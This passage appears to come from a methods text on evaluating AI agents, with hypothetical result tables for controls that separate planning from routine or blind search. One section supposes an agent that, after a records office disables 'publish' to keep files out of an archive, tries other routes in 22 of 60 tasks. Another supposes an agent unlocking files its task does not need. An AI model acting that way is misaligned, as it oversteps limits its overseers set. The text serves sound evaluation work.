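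This differs from the usual goal-absent condition, in which no transfer would help. That condition shows whether the agent makes attempts that its task doesn't need, but it may produce too few choices to measure a preference. If the agent makes a transfer in only 3% of 200 runs, the evaluator has six choices.

With 60 tasks, the results might look like this:

| Version | First choice leads to the archive |
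|---|---|
| Report must reach the archive | 44 of 60 (73%) |
| Any destination will do | 21 of 60 (35%) |

The difference is 38 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22 to 55, so the agent's choices depend heavily on where the report has to go. A comparison with random choice would have shown a difference of 57 points, but 18 of those points come from the agent's preferences.

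The baseline can be too high or too low. It will be too high, making the test stricter, if the agent thinks the archive is a sensible place for a report even when any destination will do. It will be too low if "publish" is off because someone wants to keep files out of the archive, since a careful agent will then avoid the two working commands. The evaluator should therefore measure first choices in a version where "publish" is merely out of order. Choosing at random which two commands work in each task also helps, because a preference for certain names or positions will then succeed only one time in six on average.

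An agent could beat the baseline with a simple rule, such as picking any command whose entry mentions the archive, because it has no reason to apply that rule when the destination doesn't matter. The evaluator therefore still needs to run simple scripts on the task, as in the detour test.

So far, the agent has been allowed to use another route. To study circumvention, the evaluator repeats the 60 tasks with a notice that the records office has disabled "publish" to keep new files out of the archive. Suppose the agent reports the problem in 38 tasks and tries another command in the other 22. Suppose also that the first command it tries works in 16 of those 22 (73%). The agent would then seem to find forbidden routes about as well as permitted ones. This comparison is weaker than the previous one, because the agent may break the rule mainly when it sees an easy route.

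### Using two controls together

Twelve commands are too few for a test that removes feedback, because an agent that never repeats a command will find a working one within five tries 68% of the time, even if it learns nothing from its failures. The evaluator therefore needs the longer version of the task, in which the agent must send four commands in the right order and there are 625 possible scripts.

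This version can combine two controls. The first is whether the evaluator reports how many commands worked. The second is whether the commands are ordinary ones in their usual order or invented ones in a new order. The table gives hypothetical results for two agents, each limited to 20 scripts per task.

| Version | Agent E succeeds | Agent F succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar commands, with reports | 96% | 95% |
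| Familiar commands, no reports | 91% | 90% |
| New commands, with reports | 93% | 92% |
| New commands, no reports | 12% | 87% |

The evaluator has to apply both changes in the same run, because an agent can pass each test separately without planning by switching methods. Both agents would pass if the evaluator only withheld the reports, but either could be following a routine instead of planning. They would also pass if the evaluator only changed the commands, when either could be searching instead. Agent E may follow a routine when it knows the commands and search when it gets reports. With the commands changed and the reports withheld, its success falls to 12%, not far above the 3.2% it would achieve by guessing. Agent F still succeeds in 87% of tasks under these conditions, so it must usually be working out the order from the manual.

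Evaluators can also combine the goal-absent control with an inert lock to learn why an agent tries to unlock a file its task doesn't need. The goal-absent control shows that the agent isn't doing this for the task, but it could be following a routine or seeking the contents for another purpose. Placing an open copy of the file beside the locked one makes the lock inert. An agent that wants the contents can read the copy, while one with a routine that any lock triggers will still try to unlock the original. The inert lock wouldn't be enough by itself, because an agent that needed the file for its task would read the copy too. The combination can't distinguish an agent following a routine from one that wants the ability to unlock files, since both would try to unlock the original.

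Some explanations remain hard to tell apart even with several controls. Agent F may have so many routines that one fits each new manual. New commands and orders make this less likely, but the evaluator can't rule it out without knowing what the model was trained on. If a routine is so general that the agent can use it to read any manual, predict where each command leads and choose accordingly, it counts as planning under the definition used here.

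An evaluator can't tell blind retrying from feedback-guided search when every denial is the same, as with a network filter that always returns a bare refusal, because the agent gets no feedback to guide its search. To tell them apart, the evaluator must add informative reports.

Search and planning also look alike when there is no manual, as in the Lockbox. Once the agent has succeeded, the evaluator can ask it to send a file to a new destination under the same rules. An agent that has learned where the commands lead can often go straight there, while one that has only remembered a sequence that worked has to search again.
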